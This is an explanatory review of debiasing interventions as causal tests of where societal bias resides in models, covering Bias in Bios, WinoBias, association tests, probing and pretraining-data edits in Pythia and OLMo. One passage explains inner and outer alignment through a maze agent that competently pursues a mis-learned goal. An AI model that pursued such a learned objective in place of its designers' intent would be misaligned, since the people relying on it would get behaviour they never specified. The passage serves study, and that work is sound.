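# Debiasing interventions as tests of where societal bias resides in a model

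## What the tests ask and the ideas behind them

A debiasing intervention is a change to a machine-learning model, or to its training data, that aims to reduce a societal bias. A societal bias is a systematic difference in how a model treats or describes social groups, such as a tendency to link surgeons with men. People who make such a change usually want to know whether it reduces the bias, but the result can also serve as a test of where the bias came from and how the model represents it, whether or not the bias goes down. For example, if a stereotype disappears once certain sentences are removed from the training text, those sentences helped produce it.

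### A classifier that misses female surgeons

For *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 English-language biographies of people in 28 occupations from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They removed each biography's opening sentence, which states the person's occupation, and trained several classifiers to predict the occupation from the rest. The simplest classifier used a "bag of words", a record of which words occur in a biography regardless of their order. It correctly identified 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female surgeons.

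Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data. Among the surgeons whom the classifier got right, their share was lower:

(0.146 × 0.545) / (0.146 × 0.545 + 0.854 × 0.71) ≈ 0.116

A recruiter who used this tool to search for surgeons would therefore see a pool that is 11.6% female, drawn from a profession that already has few women. Across all 28 occupations, the gap between the two recognition rates correlated at 0.85 with the share of women in the occupation.

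De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted the most obvious signs of gender, first names and gendered words ("he", "she", "Mr", "Ms" and the like), from the biographies and retrained the classifiers. Overall accuracy stayed roughly the same. The gaps shrank but did not close, and the correlation for the bag-of-words classifier fell only to 0.74. The scrubbed biographies still contained plenty of information about gender. Another classifier predicted the subject's gender from them with 65.5% accuracy using a bag of words and 68.2% using a neural network, compared with 50% by chance, because the researchers had balanced men and women within every occupation. Some of this information is in proxy cues, features that point to a group without naming it, such as a mention of a husband.

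De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the remaining gap may exist because men and women describe themselves differently or have different specialisms within the same occupation. The training set may also hold too few female surgeons for a classifier to learn what their biographies have in common. Or the association may have come from outside the biographies. One of the classifiers, a neural network, took as input word vectors (lists of numbers representing each word) that a separate program had computed from a different portion of Common Crawl. A version of this network was trained on scrubbed biographies, which did not contain the word "she". It still gave "she" a great deal of weight when it later processed biographies that included the word. The researchers attribute this to the word vectors, through which the association could enter even though the training biographies had been scrubbed.

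### How a language model learns, and where bias can enter

Current language models take this reliance on earlier training much further. A developer first pretrains the model on a very large general corpus by having it predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a stretch of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm called gradient descent adjusts the model's numerical parameters to make the correct tokens slightly more likely. Whatever the model learns about surgeons in this way comes from the text around words such as "surgeon", not from a supplied definition. Fine-tuning is later training on a smaller dataset for a particular task or desired behaviour. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers often start with curated pairs of prompts and responses, then move on to preference learning, in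 which people compare two answers and training moves the model towards the kind they prefer.

OLMo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, makes these stages unusually easy to inspect because the institute released the training data and a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) for each one. The pretrained base model went through supervised fine-tuning on about 2.1 million instruction–response pairs, then training on preference pairs, then reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can verify. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had the base model and its three successors write 9,600 short narratives about workers. The prompts specified each worker's occupation and education but not their gender. Compared with the base model, the odds of a female character were 2.31 times as high after supervised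 fine-tuning, 2.77 times after preference training and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. Women appeared more often than they do in the American workforce, except in the most male-dominated occupations. The ordering of occupations persisted, however, with carpenters and mechanics still the least likely to be women.

Gadhia and colleagues looked for the source of the shift in the supervised fine-tuning data and did not find it. Female-coded words outnumber male-coded ones there by only 7.7%, and mentions of the fifteen occupations in the study lean male, opposite to the shift. The evidence comes from one model family at one size, and counting words is a weaker test than changing them and retraining the model. Still, the result suggests that the composition of a model's latest training set is not enough to infer the model's bias.

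Between the text that goes in and the text that comes out lie the model's representations. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that typically runs to a few thousand entries, and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which revises the vector in light of the surrounding tokens. The vectors at these intermediate layers are what researchers mean by internal representations. Some directions in this space of numbers correspond to recognisable properties. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, found one for a user's expertise. They averaged the vectors that a model produced for sentences typical of an expert ("I've studied this topic in depth for years"), did the same for a novice's sentences, and subtracted the second average from the first. The difference is a vector e. For a new prompt whose final token has the vector h, the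 expertise score is the length of h along that direction:

E = h · e / ‖e‖

To check that the direction affects the model's behavior, Fuentes and Mueller added or subtracted multiples of e while the model ran. In a task where Llama-3-8B had to accept or reject candidates for an IT job, subtraction lowered the share it accepted from 95.3% to 41.2%. They then added a remark about the person asking, such as "I'm a woman", to the end of professional questions. The expertise score shifted with the user's gender, race and income. The difficulty of the language in the model's answers varied with income but hardly at all with gender or race. The shifts in the score did not always follow stereotypes (Gemma-2-9B scored low-income, Hispanic and Black users high), and someone who looked only at the answers would have missed most of them.

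Bias can enter at several points along this route. The most familiar is the corpus, and *BIPOLAR* (2025), a framework for evaluating bias, gives the example of text that associates programmers mostly with men. Filtering the corpus can also introduce bias. Frauen and colleagues note that filters for toxic language may disproportionately remove text written in dialect. Labels are a second point of entry, since the people who write them bring their own assumptions. In preference learning, the label is a human judgement about which answer is better. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues, without measuring the effect, that tuning a model to such judgements may pass on the judges' implicit biases.

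The training objective can do harm even when every label is correct. An objective usually averages the error over all examples, so if one surgeon in seven is a woman, a classifier can misclassify many of the women with little effect on its score. The learning algorithm may also amplify bias, making a model's outputs more skewed than its data. In *Position*, a paper that urges researchers to study how training produces behaviour, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) cite experiments on amplification by Hall and colleagues (2022). Amplification occurred mainly when group membership was easier to recognise than the category the model was supposed to learn. Those experiments used classifiers in controlled settings, and it is unclear how far the results apply to language models. Finally, the fine-tuning set can reduce an inherited bias or introduce a new one. *Multi-Persona Thinking for Bias Mitigation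 in Large Language Models* (2026) lists amplification during fine-tuning among the recognised sources of bias.

### Specification failure and learned structure

These points of entry suggest two kinds of explanation. The first is a specification failure, in which the data, labels or objective specify the wrong behaviour, so a model that learns them well is biased. The surgeon classifier is at least partly an example, because gender cues help predict occupation in the biographies and training for accuracy therefore rewards using them. The second is learned structure, meaning the features and computations inside the trained model that produce the bias and may persist after someone corrects the data. The word vectors are a small example, since they brought "she" into a network whose own training text never contained the word.

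The pair resembles a distinction from research on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what their designers intend. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the terms "outer alignment" and "inner alignment". A training process selects a model by some criterion, called the base objective. Outer alignment is the problem of closing the gap between the base objective and what the programmers want. The trained model may itself be an optimizer, which in the paper's definition means that it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Inner alignment is the problem of closing the gap between this internal objective, called the mesa-objective, and the base objective.

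Their illustration is an agent that learns to navigate mazes and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door. In training, all the doors are red. An agent that pursues doors and an agent that pursues red things earn the same reward, so training does not favor either one. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the second agent competently heads for the red objects, even though the reward correctly specified doors.

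Inner alignment in this original sense does not apply to the surgeon classifier. Hubinger and colleagues state that networks that classify images are in general not optimizers, and the same seems true of one that classifies biographies. The terms need broader definitions to cover societal bias. Outer alignment then means that the training objective and its data match what the designers want. Inner alignment means that what the trained model has come to pursue or compute matches the training objective. Researchers dispute how cleanly real failures sort into the two, but roughly, a specification failure is a problem of outer alignment, and learned structure looks like a problem of inner alignment.

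Put together with debiasing, the distinction yields a simple inference:

- If changing the data removes the bias, the fault lay in the specification.
- If the bias survives in the representations, it is learned structure.

The owner of the surgeon classifier could use this inference to decide whether to spend money on better biographies or on changes inside the model. Without such a diagnosis, developers tend to fix the problems they can see. Biderman and colleagues recall that when OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 produced mostly white men for prompts like "CEO", the company quietly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. The pictures became more varied, but the model stayed the same. The results of actual interventions will test whether the inference is sound.

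### What an intervention can establish

Where a bias came from is a causal question, and comparing existing models rarely answers it. Two models from different companies, for example, differ in corpus, size, objective and fine-tuning all at once. Frauen and colleagues set out the problem in the standard notation of causal inference. Let A be a choice the developer makes, such as the mixture of training data, and let Y be an outcome, such as a bias score. Y(a) is the outcome that would follow if the developer set A to a. The effect of choosing a over a′ is the expected difference E[Y(a) − Y(a′)]. Researchers can observe only one of these two outcomes in any single model. To get the other, they intervene by changing one thing and holding the rest fixed, then compare the results.

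For training data, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, spell out what this involves:

1. Choose test items on which the model shows the behaviour in question at some checkpoint, t.
2. In the batch of text between checkpoint t − 1 and checkpoint t, find the documents that might be responsible.
3. Edit those documents and leave all the others alone.
4. Go back to checkpoint t − 1, restore the internal state of the training algorithm as well as the model, and train on the edited batch.
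5. Compare the new checkpoint with the original checkpoint t on the chosen items.

In one study, researchers swapped the gender of pronouns in documents that mention particular professions. Both versions of the model share a starting point and all the unedited text, so a difference between them can reasonably count as an effect of the swap.

Holding everything else fixed is difficult. Adding sentences about female surgeons to a corpus changes its gender balance, but it also makes the corpus longer and increases the share of text about surgery. Researchers therefore need a matched control, an intervention of the same size without the debiasing content, such as duplicating random sentences. Biderman and colleagues also point to evidence that even high-level findings can depend on the random seed, the number that fixes the arbitrary choices at the start of training, so a single pair of training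 runs is weak evidence for a causal claim.

A successful comparison shows that something is a cause of the bias, but not that it is the only cause. Nadkarni and colleagues adopt a definition under which a property of the data causes a behaviour if a controlled change to the property measurably changes the behaviour. The behaviour need not disappear, and there may be other causes. They say their own results show that their edits did not capture the sole cause.

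The biographies illustrate both halves of the point. When De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names from the test biographies and swapped the remaining gendered words, "he" for "she" and so on, the bag-of-words classifier changed its prediction for 5.5% of them. Gendered words are therefore a cause of its predictions. When they deleted the gendered words and retrained, gaps remained, so those words cannot be the whole cause. (The swap also answers a narrower question than one might like. It reveals what the classifier would predict for the same text with the other gender's pronouns, and a surgeon of the other gender might have written a different text.)

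The opposite mistake is also possible, since removing a genuine cause may change little if another cue takes its place. In the neural network trained without gendered pronouns, the word "women" received larger attention weights, a measure of how heavily the network draws on each word, in all the occupations. This looks like substitution, although attention weights are only indirect evidence of what drives a prediction.

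Four interventions supply most of the evidence on where societal bias resides, and they differ in what they change:

- Reweighting makes some training examples count more than others, so that a group and an outcome, such as men and surgery, no longer go together statistically.
- Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) adds copies of training sentences with the group terms swapped, for instance "she" in place of "he".
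- Fine-tuning on a chosen set of examples alters the parameters of a model that has already gone through pretraining, and leaves the original corpus as it was.
- Concept erasure edits the representations themselves, so that a chosen class of probes (small classifiers that read a property such as gender from a model's vectors) can no longer recover the concept.

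## Measuring bias in outputs and in internal representations

Researchers measure the effect of these interventions by comparing the model's bias before and after the change, so they must first choose what to measure. They can measure two kinds of bias. Extrinsic bias is bias in a model's behaviour on a task, such as unequal accuracy for women and men. Intrinsic bias is bias in the model's internal representations or raw word predictions, apart from any task.

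A single number from either group can mislead. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026), an audit of software that ranks job applicants, compared the ranking of an original set of applications with nine variants designed to reveal bias. All nine passed the usual test of how many candidates stay in the top ten, and other common metrics also came out clean. Only metrics of rank stability and ranking quality turned up irregularities. (One of the ranking-quality warnings had nothing to do with bias, since the original applications set it off too.)

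### Gaps in performance on a task

For the biographies in Bias in Bios, De-Arteaga and colleagues measure bias by the true-positive-rate (TPR) gap. The TPR for gender g and occupation y is the share of people of that gender and occupation whom the classifier labels correctly:

TPR(g, y) = P(Ŷ = y | G = g, Y = y)

Here Y is the true occupation, Ŷ is the predicted occupation and G is the person's gender. The gap is the women's rate minus the men's. For the bag-of-words classifier and surgeons, it is 0.545 − 0.71 = −0.165, a disadvantage of 16.5 percentage points for women.

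Twenty-eight occupations produce 28 gaps, and there is more than one way to combine them. Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, report both the sum of the absolute gaps and the correlation between each occupation's gap and its share of women. Two invented models show how far these can diverge:

| Share of women in the occupation | Gap in model A | Gap in model B |
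|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.01 | −0.20 |
| 50% | 0.00 | +0.20 |
| 90% | +0.01 | −0.20 |
| Sum of absolute gaps | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Correlation with share of women | 1 | 0 |

Model A has tiny gaps between women and men that line up perfectly with the stereotype, while Model B has large gaps that follow no stereotype. Some studies, including *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022), divide the two rates instead of subtracting them. The surgeon figure then becomes 0.545 / 0.71 ≈ 0.77, which is not comparable with a gap of −0.165.

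The TPR also leaves out false positives. In hate speech detection, a false positive censors a harmless message, while a false negative lets abuse through. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) trained detectors on word vectors from two algorithms, word2vec and fastText. They measured recall (another name for the TPR) and precision, the share of flagged messages that really are hate speech. With both algorithms, recall was 6 points lower for hate speech aimed at men than for hate speech aimed at women. Precision was 10 points higher for hate speech aimed at men with fastText, but 4 points lower with word2vec. A researcher who measured only recall would conclude that the two sets of vectors were equally biased.

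Three broader measures compare whole distributions. Orgad and colleagues compute each as a distance between two probability distributions, where r is the model's prediction, y the true label and z the person's gender:

- Independence compares P(r | z) with P(r), for example the predictions for women with the predictions for everyone.
- Separation compares P(r | y, z) with P(r | y), so it looks for differences among people who have the same occupation.
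- Sufficiency compares P(y | r, z) with P(y | r), so it looks at people who received the same prediction and checks whether their true occupations differ by gender.

Independence and separation can conflict. If most surgeons in the data are men, a classifier that never makes a mistake has no separation gap but still violates independence.

The second standard task is coreference resolution, working out which words in a text refer to the same person or thing. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2018) introduced WinoBias, a test set of 3,160 sentences about 40 occupations. In a typical sentence, a physician hires a secretary because "he" was overwhelmed with clients. The pronoun refers to the physician whether it is "he" or "she". The two versions are classified using American labour statistics. Most physicians are men, so the version with "he" is pro-stereotypical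 and the version with "she" is anti-stereotypical. This is a Type 1 sentence, in which a system needs knowledge of the world to find the right person. In Type 2 sentences, the grammar is enough to identify the person, as when a secretary calls the physician and tells "him" about a new patient.

The bias score is the difference in performance between the pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical halves of the test, usually measured in F1, which combines precision and recall. The best published system at the time, a neural network, scored 76.0 on pro-stereotypical Type 1 sentences and 49.4 on anti-stereotypical ones, a gap of 26.6 points. On Type 2 sentences it scored 88.7 and 75.2, a gap of 13.5 points.

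The smaller gap on Type 2 suggests that the system relied on gender less when it had other cues. Zhao and colleagues checked this on ordinary text by swapping the genders throughout part of OntoNotes, a corpus commonly used to train and test coreference systems. The neural system's F1 fell only from 66.4 to 65.9. So the system looks severely biased on hard sentences and almost unbiased on ordinary ones, and both results are correct. Zhao and colleagues add that WinoBias can show that a system is biased, but a system that passes may still be biased in other ways.

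### Associations in word predictions and vectors

Intrinsic measures are attractive because they need no labelled task. Pronoun ranking uses the model's own word predictions. In the version that Steed and colleagues adapted from earlier work, a researcher fills templates such as "[pronoun] is a [occupation]" and records the probability p that the model gives to each version. The researcher then hides the occupation and records the probability again, as a baseline π. The score for an occupation is

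log(p_she / π_she) − log(p_he / π_he)

Suppose inserting "nurse" makes the "she" version 3 times as probable as its baseline and the "he" version 0.6 times as probable as its own. The score is then log 3 − log 0.6 = log 5, or about 1.6, in the direction of women.

Dividing by the baseline isolates the effect of the occupation but also removes any general tendency to predict "he". Belem, Seshadri and colleagues (2024) found in *Are Models Biased on Text Without Gender-Related Language?* that this tendency can be large. They wrote sentence pairs that differ only in the pronoun and contain no words that occur much more often near "he" or near "she" in a large training corpus. They counted a model as neutral on a pair if neither version was more than 1.65 times as probable as the other. The 28 models they tested were neutral on only 9% to 41% of the pairs. For "We appreciate that he's here" and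 its counterpart with "she", 22 of the 28 models favoured "he". Whether this counts as societal bias is debatable. Zhao and colleagues found that over 80% of the people or characters whom OntoNotes refers to by a gendered pronoun are male, so a model that predicts such text well would be expected to favour "he".

StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks, also compare sentences. Each item pairs a more stereotypical version of a sentence with a less stereotypical one, and the bias score is the percentage of items on which the model gives the more stereotypical version the higher probability. A score of 50% is supposed to mean no bias, but the score ignores how strong each preference is. A model that slightly favours the stereotype in every pair scores 100%, while a model that strongly favours it in half the pairs and strongly favours the alternative in the rest scores 50%. Belem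 and colleagues' threshold of 1.65 avoids this problem, but someone has to choose the threshold.

Association tests work on the vectors themselves. The most common is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which its creators modelled on a psychological test of implicit associations in people. It takes two sets of target words, X and Y (such as career words and family words), and two sets of attribute words, A and B (such as male and female words). The association of a single word w is

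s(w) = mean cos(w, a) over a in A − mean cos(w, b) over b in B

where the cosine, cos, is close to 1 when two vectors point in nearly the same direction. The effect size is

[mean s(x) over X − mean s(y) over Y] / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

By convention, an effect size of 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Because the effect size is a ratio, an intervention that shrank every association to a tenth of its size would leave it unchanged. The result also depends heavily on the researcher's choice of words for the lists.

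WEAT assumes that each word has one vector, but in a modern language model a word's vector changes with the sentence around it. The Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT) therefore collects each word's vectors from many sentences, computes an effect size for each of many random selections of these vectors, and averages the results, giving more weight to more precise estimates. When Orgad and colleagues applied CEAT to RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, using 10,000 Reddit sentences per word, they detected bias with only one of the standard word lists. This result does not show that RoBERTa had almost no bias.

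### Reading gender from the vectors with a probe

A probe is more flexible because it does not depend on a short list of words. To train one, a researcher freezes the model, runs labelled texts through it (such as biographies marked with the subject's gender) and saves the vector the model produces for each text at a chosen layer. The researcher then trains a small classifier to predict the label from the vector and tests it on unseen texts. The extractability of the labelled property is how easily the classifier can predict it.

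High accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems, because the probe is itself a learner. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that a sufficiently powerful probe can recover any property computable from the input. Given the biography, it could in principle learn to find the word "she" on its own, however the language model had processed the text.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check. They train the same kind of probe on a control task, in which each word has an arbitrary label that the probe can only memorise. They call the difference selectivity:

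selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe that scores 90% on gender and 85% on arbitrary labels has a selectivity of 5 points, and most of its success may be memorisation. Correcting for this can change a conclusion. Hewitt and Liang compared two layers of ELMo, an early language model, and found that small differences in accuracy at identifying parts of speech went with large differences in selectivity. However, control tasks are an imperfect check on the probe because accuracy on them also depends partly on the representations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran control tasks on a model with random parameters and found that accuracy dropped substantially, when it should have stayed the same if only the probe mattered.

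Minimum-description-length probing, which Voita and Titov (2020) introduced in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measures how much effort the probe needs as well as how well it does. Imagine sending the gender labels of n biographies to someone who already has the vectors. With two equally likely labels and no use of the vectors, each label costs one bit, so the whole message costs n bits. A probe can shorten it:

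1. Send the labels of a small first block at full price, one bit each.
2. Train a probe on that block and use its predictions to encode the next one. A label to which the probe gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits, which is 0.07 bits when p is 0.95 and 4.3 bits when p is 0.05.
3. Retrain the probe on all the labels sent so far, encode the next block, and continue to the end.

The total number of bits is the code length L, and the compression score for n labels is n / L. If 1,000 labels take 250 bits, the score is 4. A score near 1 means the vectors saved almost no bits. If two probes both reach 95% accuracy but one gets there after only 2% of the data, that probe has a shorter code and a higher score. Voita and Titov also found the results more stable than those of standard probes.

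Even a good compression score needs a baseline. Orgad and colleagues obtained a compression of 5.61 for gender from a RoBERTa with random parameters, which had learned nothing about women or men. This was higher than the 4.12 they obtained after ordinary fine-tuning on the biographies. Presumably words such as "she" leave a recognisable trace in any vector computed from them.

A probe can read information that the model doesn't use, and overlooking this is the most common misreading of probes. A language model needs gender information for innocent purposes, such as choosing between "himself" and "herself", and the same information may not affect its assessment of a surgeon. To find out whether it does, a researcher has to alter the representation and see whether the output changes, as Fuentes and Mueller did with their expertise direction. A linear probe that finds nothing at one layer is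 also weak evidence that the information is absent, because it may be there in another form or at another layer.

A model can also use gender information without producing a gap in results between women and men. In De-Arteaga and colleagues' experiments, the neural network still gave some weight to the word "women" in occupations where it recognised women and men about equally well. It may have used gender to tell apart similar occupations with different gender balances, such as physician and surgeon.

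### How well intrinsic scores predict behaviour

Much early work on debiasing reduced an intrinsic score and assumed that behaviour would improve. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested this assumption across hundreds of trained models. They trained word vectors, measured their bias with WEAT, trained a task model on top of them and measured its gaps in precision and recall. They then altered the vectors to reduce or increase bias and repeated the measurements, which gave a wide enough range of scores to look for a correlation between the two measures. They made these changes either by removing selected sentences from the training text or by adjusting the finished vectors, for example by moving "she" closer to "analyst" and away from "housekeeper".

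The researchers found no correlation that held across tasks and languages. The clearest was a moderate positive correlation for English coreference with word2vec, which disappeared with fastText. In English hate speech detection, WEAT and the gap in recall rose together when the researchers adjusted the vectors but moved in opposite directions when they changed the text. In Spanish hate speech detection, neither gender bias nor bias against migrants showed an overall positive correlation.

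Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, suspected that the two kinds of score had been measuring different biases. One of the standard WEAT lists contrasts mathematics with the arts, whereas WinoBias is about occupations. They built 45 sets of word vectors with varying amounts of bias and ran WEAT on the occupations and pronouns from WinoBias. The correlation with the WinoBias gap was between 0.83 and 0.91, compared with close to zero for the standard lists. For hate speech, correlations remained weak even with matched words. Even where the correlation was strong, vectors with a WEAT score of zero were still associated with an F1 gap of about 0.1 (10 points on the scale above).

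Results for full language models follow a similar pattern. Orgad and colleagues found that compression explained 82% of the variation in the F1 gap on WinoBias but very little of most gaps on the biographies, at least before a further test described with their main results. Their intrinsic and extrinsic scores came from the same dataset. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) repeated one of the comparisons with an intrinsic score from WinoBias, and the correlation disappeared (r² = 0.025). Steed and colleagues found a correlation between pronoun ranking and TPR ratios in RoBERTa, but bias in the fine-tuning data accounted for most of it.

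An intrinsic score is therefore a reasonable guide to behaviour only when someone has shown that it tracks that behaviour for the same bias and preferably on the same data. It is better used here as evidence about the representations, reported alongside an extrinsic score.

### Controls

Chance is the simplest of several reasons a before-and-after comparison can mislead, whatever the measure. When Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on the original biographies with ten random seeds, the correlation between the TPR gaps and the share of women averaged 0.76, with a standard deviation of 0.07. Two runs of the same procedure could easily differ by 0.1, so an improvement of that size in one run is weak evidence that an intervention reduced bias. Probes also need to be run with several seeds.

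Side effects of the intervention are another problem, and the matched control for them depends on what the researcher changed. If the researcher balanced a dataset by deleting men's biographies, the control is to delete the same number of biographies at random. If the researcher changed the vectors, the control might be to add random noise or remove a random direction. Steed and colleagues, for example, included models whose word vectors they had altered with random noise and models with no pretraining, alongside their debiased models.

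A model can show no bias gap because it performs badly. A coreference system that chose at random between the two people in each WinoBias sentence would be right about half the time on both pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. Researchers therefore check general capability on a separate test, and it also helps to report the two scores behind the gap. When Zhao and colleagues combined several debiasing methods, the neural system's Type 1 gap fell from 26.6 to 1.1 points, while its F1 on OntoNotes fell only from 67.7 to 66.3. The anti-stereotypical score rose from 49.4 to 62.8, but the pro-stereotypical score fell from 76.0 to 63.9, so some of the system's earlier success apparently depended on the stereotype.

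The evaluation prompts should differ from the material used for debiasing. If a researcher trains a model on sentences about nurses with "he" and "she" swapped, a test on similar sentences may show only that the model has learned those sentences. A test is harder if it uses other occupations, other sentence forms and cues other than pronouns. *Second Order WinoBias (SoWinoBias) Test Set for Latent Gender Bias Detection* (2021) tests indirect associations, whereas WinoBias covers only explicit gender words. The same caution applies to the high correlations that Katô and Miyao report, because they altered their vectors with expanded versions of the word lists they then used for WEAT. WinoBias has only 40 occupations, so a probe could memorise which ones are stereotypically female. Orgad and colleagues therefore added occupations to the probe's training data gradually and always tested it on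 occupations it had not yet seen.

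## Changing the pretraining data

The most direct test of whether a bias comes from the training text is to edit the suspect documents, retrain from an earlier checkpoint and compare the two models, as Nadkarni and colleagues propose. The main obstacle is the computing time required. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) reports that even one pretraining run of a model like Google's BERT (2018), which is tiny by current standards, takes more than 500 hours of processor time on current hardware. Researchers have therefore edited only part of the text or trained much smaller models, and both shortcuts limit the conclusions they can draw.

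### Swapping the gender of a sentence

The best-known edit is counterfactual data augmentation (CDA), which adds gender-swapped copies of sentences to the corpus. *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025) gives the example of adding "the woman programmed at her computer" to a corpus that contains "the guy programmed at his computer".

Suppose a corpus contains 90 sentences that refer to a surgeon as "he" and 10 that use "she". After CDA there are 100 of each, so the share with "she" has risen from 10% to 50%. The same happens with every other word in those sentences. If the male surgeons often play golf, the corpus now has just as many female surgeons who do, and within these sentences golf no longer predicts the pronoun. However, the corpus also contains twice as many of these sentences as before, which is why CDA needs a matched control. A variant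 called counterfactual data substitution avoids the extra length by replacing original sentences instead of adding copies. (Replacing all of them would merely reverse the stereotype, so a balanced corpus requires swapping about half.)

English pronouns complicate even this simple edit. "His" should become "her" in "his book" but "hers" in "the book was his". "Her" should become "his" in "her book" but "him" in "I met her". A program that replaces words from a fixed list will get some of these wrong. Nadkarni and colleagues used a dependency parser, a program that labels the grammatical role of each word, to choose the right form.

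Other swaps are grammatical but false or strange. *Language Models Get a Gender Makeover* (Thakur, Jain and colleagues, 2023), which uses related edits for fine-tuning, gives the example of a woman who needs to see a gynecologist. The sentence makes little sense once the pronoun is swapped, and a program can't easily tell such sentences from ones about surgeons, where the swap works. The paper also notes that any list of gendered words is incomplete and that its own covers only two genders. If a list contains pronouns but not names, "Mary finished her shift" becomes "Mary finished his shift", which still contains a cue to Mary's gender and may make the model worse at keeping track of people. This is another reason to test general capability alongside bias.

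### Editing the last part of training

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) ran an early version of the test on large language models in *Pythia*. Pythia is a family of models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order. The text and 154 checkpoints for each model are public, so anyone can return to a checkpoint and look up which text came next in training.

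The experiment returned models with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to a checkpoint 21 billion tokens before the end of training, then repeated the last 7% of training with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, another run edited the last 63 billion tokens, or 21%. Unlike CDA, this swap only changes masculine pronouns to feminine ones and doesn't keep a copy of the original sentence.

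A multiple-choice version of WinoBias measured the effect. In one item, a mover greets a librarian, and the model chooses "him" or "her" to replace "the librarian". The score is the share of items on which the model picks the stereotypical pronoun, so 0.5 means no bias. The score fell at every model size and with both amounts of altered data. The 6.9-billion-parameter model went from favouring stereotypical pronouns to favouring anti-stereotypical ones.

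A one-way swap could lower this score without weakening any association between gender and occupation. If half the items are about male-dominated occupations and half about female-dominated ones, the score is

½ × [P("him" | male-dominated) + P("her" | female-dominated)]

A model that always answered "her" would score ½ × (0 + 1) = 0.5 and appear unbiased. Training on billions of tokens with hardly any masculine pronouns probably did shift the models towards "her" in general. But that shift can't fully explain the largest model's score, because a model scores below 0.5 only if it answers "her" more often for the male-dominated occupations than for the female-dominated ones. This may have happened because the edit changed many more pronouns around the male-dominated occupations. CDA would have avoided some of this ambiguity, since it leaves equal numbers of both pronouns in the text.

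On the second measure, the gender portion of CrowS-Pairs, the preference for stereotypical sentences also fell at every model size, most clearly in the larger models. But the scores fluctuated during training, and Biderman and colleagues could not say whether the model's bias was really changing or the benchmark was unreliable. The relationship between model size and bias also seemed to differ between the two benchmarks. The researchers interpret the WinoBias results as a sign that larger models are less stereotypical, yet on CrowS-Pairs the larger models were more biased to begin with. The edited models did about as well as the originals on LAMBADA, a general test of language modelling, so the drop in bias does not seem to come from a general loss of ability.

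Each model had only one original training run on this text. The researchers considered training several copies with different random seeds but estimated that 25 seeds would cost about $10 million.

### Editing a short stretch early in training

Nadkarni and colleagues made a more selective edit in OLMo 2, an earlier family from the institute that built OLMo 3. They used models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters and retrained each over a few hundred steps at most, where a step is one update of the model's parameters. They applied their recipe as follows:

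1. They asked the model, at a given checkpoint, which person the pronoun in each WinoBias sentence refers to. They kept the sentence pairs on which it was right with the stereotypical pronoun and wrong with the other one, and separated those that favour "he" from those that favour "she".
2. In the text that the model had trained on just before that checkpoint, they searched for documents that mention the professions in those sentences. They did not check whether a pronoun in the document referred to the person with the profession.
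3. In these documents they changed every stereotypical pronoun to its opposite. If the model was biased towards men for a profession, for instance, each "he" in a document that mentioned it became "she".
4. They retrained the smaller model on the edited text from step 5,500 to step 6,000, and the larger one from step 2,000 to step 2,150.
5. They compared the gap in accuracy between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences with the gap after training on the original text, using three runs for each condition.

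The edits touched a fair number of documents but very few tokens:

| Model | Bias in the chosen items | Sentence pairs | Documents changed | Tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | Towards men | 82 | 12.1% | 0.6% |
| 1 billion | Towards women | 91 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| 7 billion | Towards men | 29 | 7.7% | 0.4% |
| 7 billion | Towards women | 18 | 4.5% | 0.4% |

The gap shrank in all four cases. The 1-billion-parameter model had the larger gap and also the larger reduction. Because the experiment ran in both directions, a general drift towards feminine pronouns cannot explain these results as easily as it might explain the Pythia results. The main weakness is that the larger model's results rest on only 18 sentence pairs, so a single changed answer moves the accuracy on one side of the gap by 5.6 points.

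A matched control would also help, such as swapping the same number of pronouns in documents that do not mention the chosen professions. If the gap shrank just as much, it would depend on the overall balance of pronouns in the text rather than their link with particular professions.

### Chance differences between runs

Nadkarni and colleagues also found that rerunning the same stretch of training gave different results, even from the same starting checkpoint and with the same text in the same order. They attribute the differences to noise that arises when many processors share the work of training.

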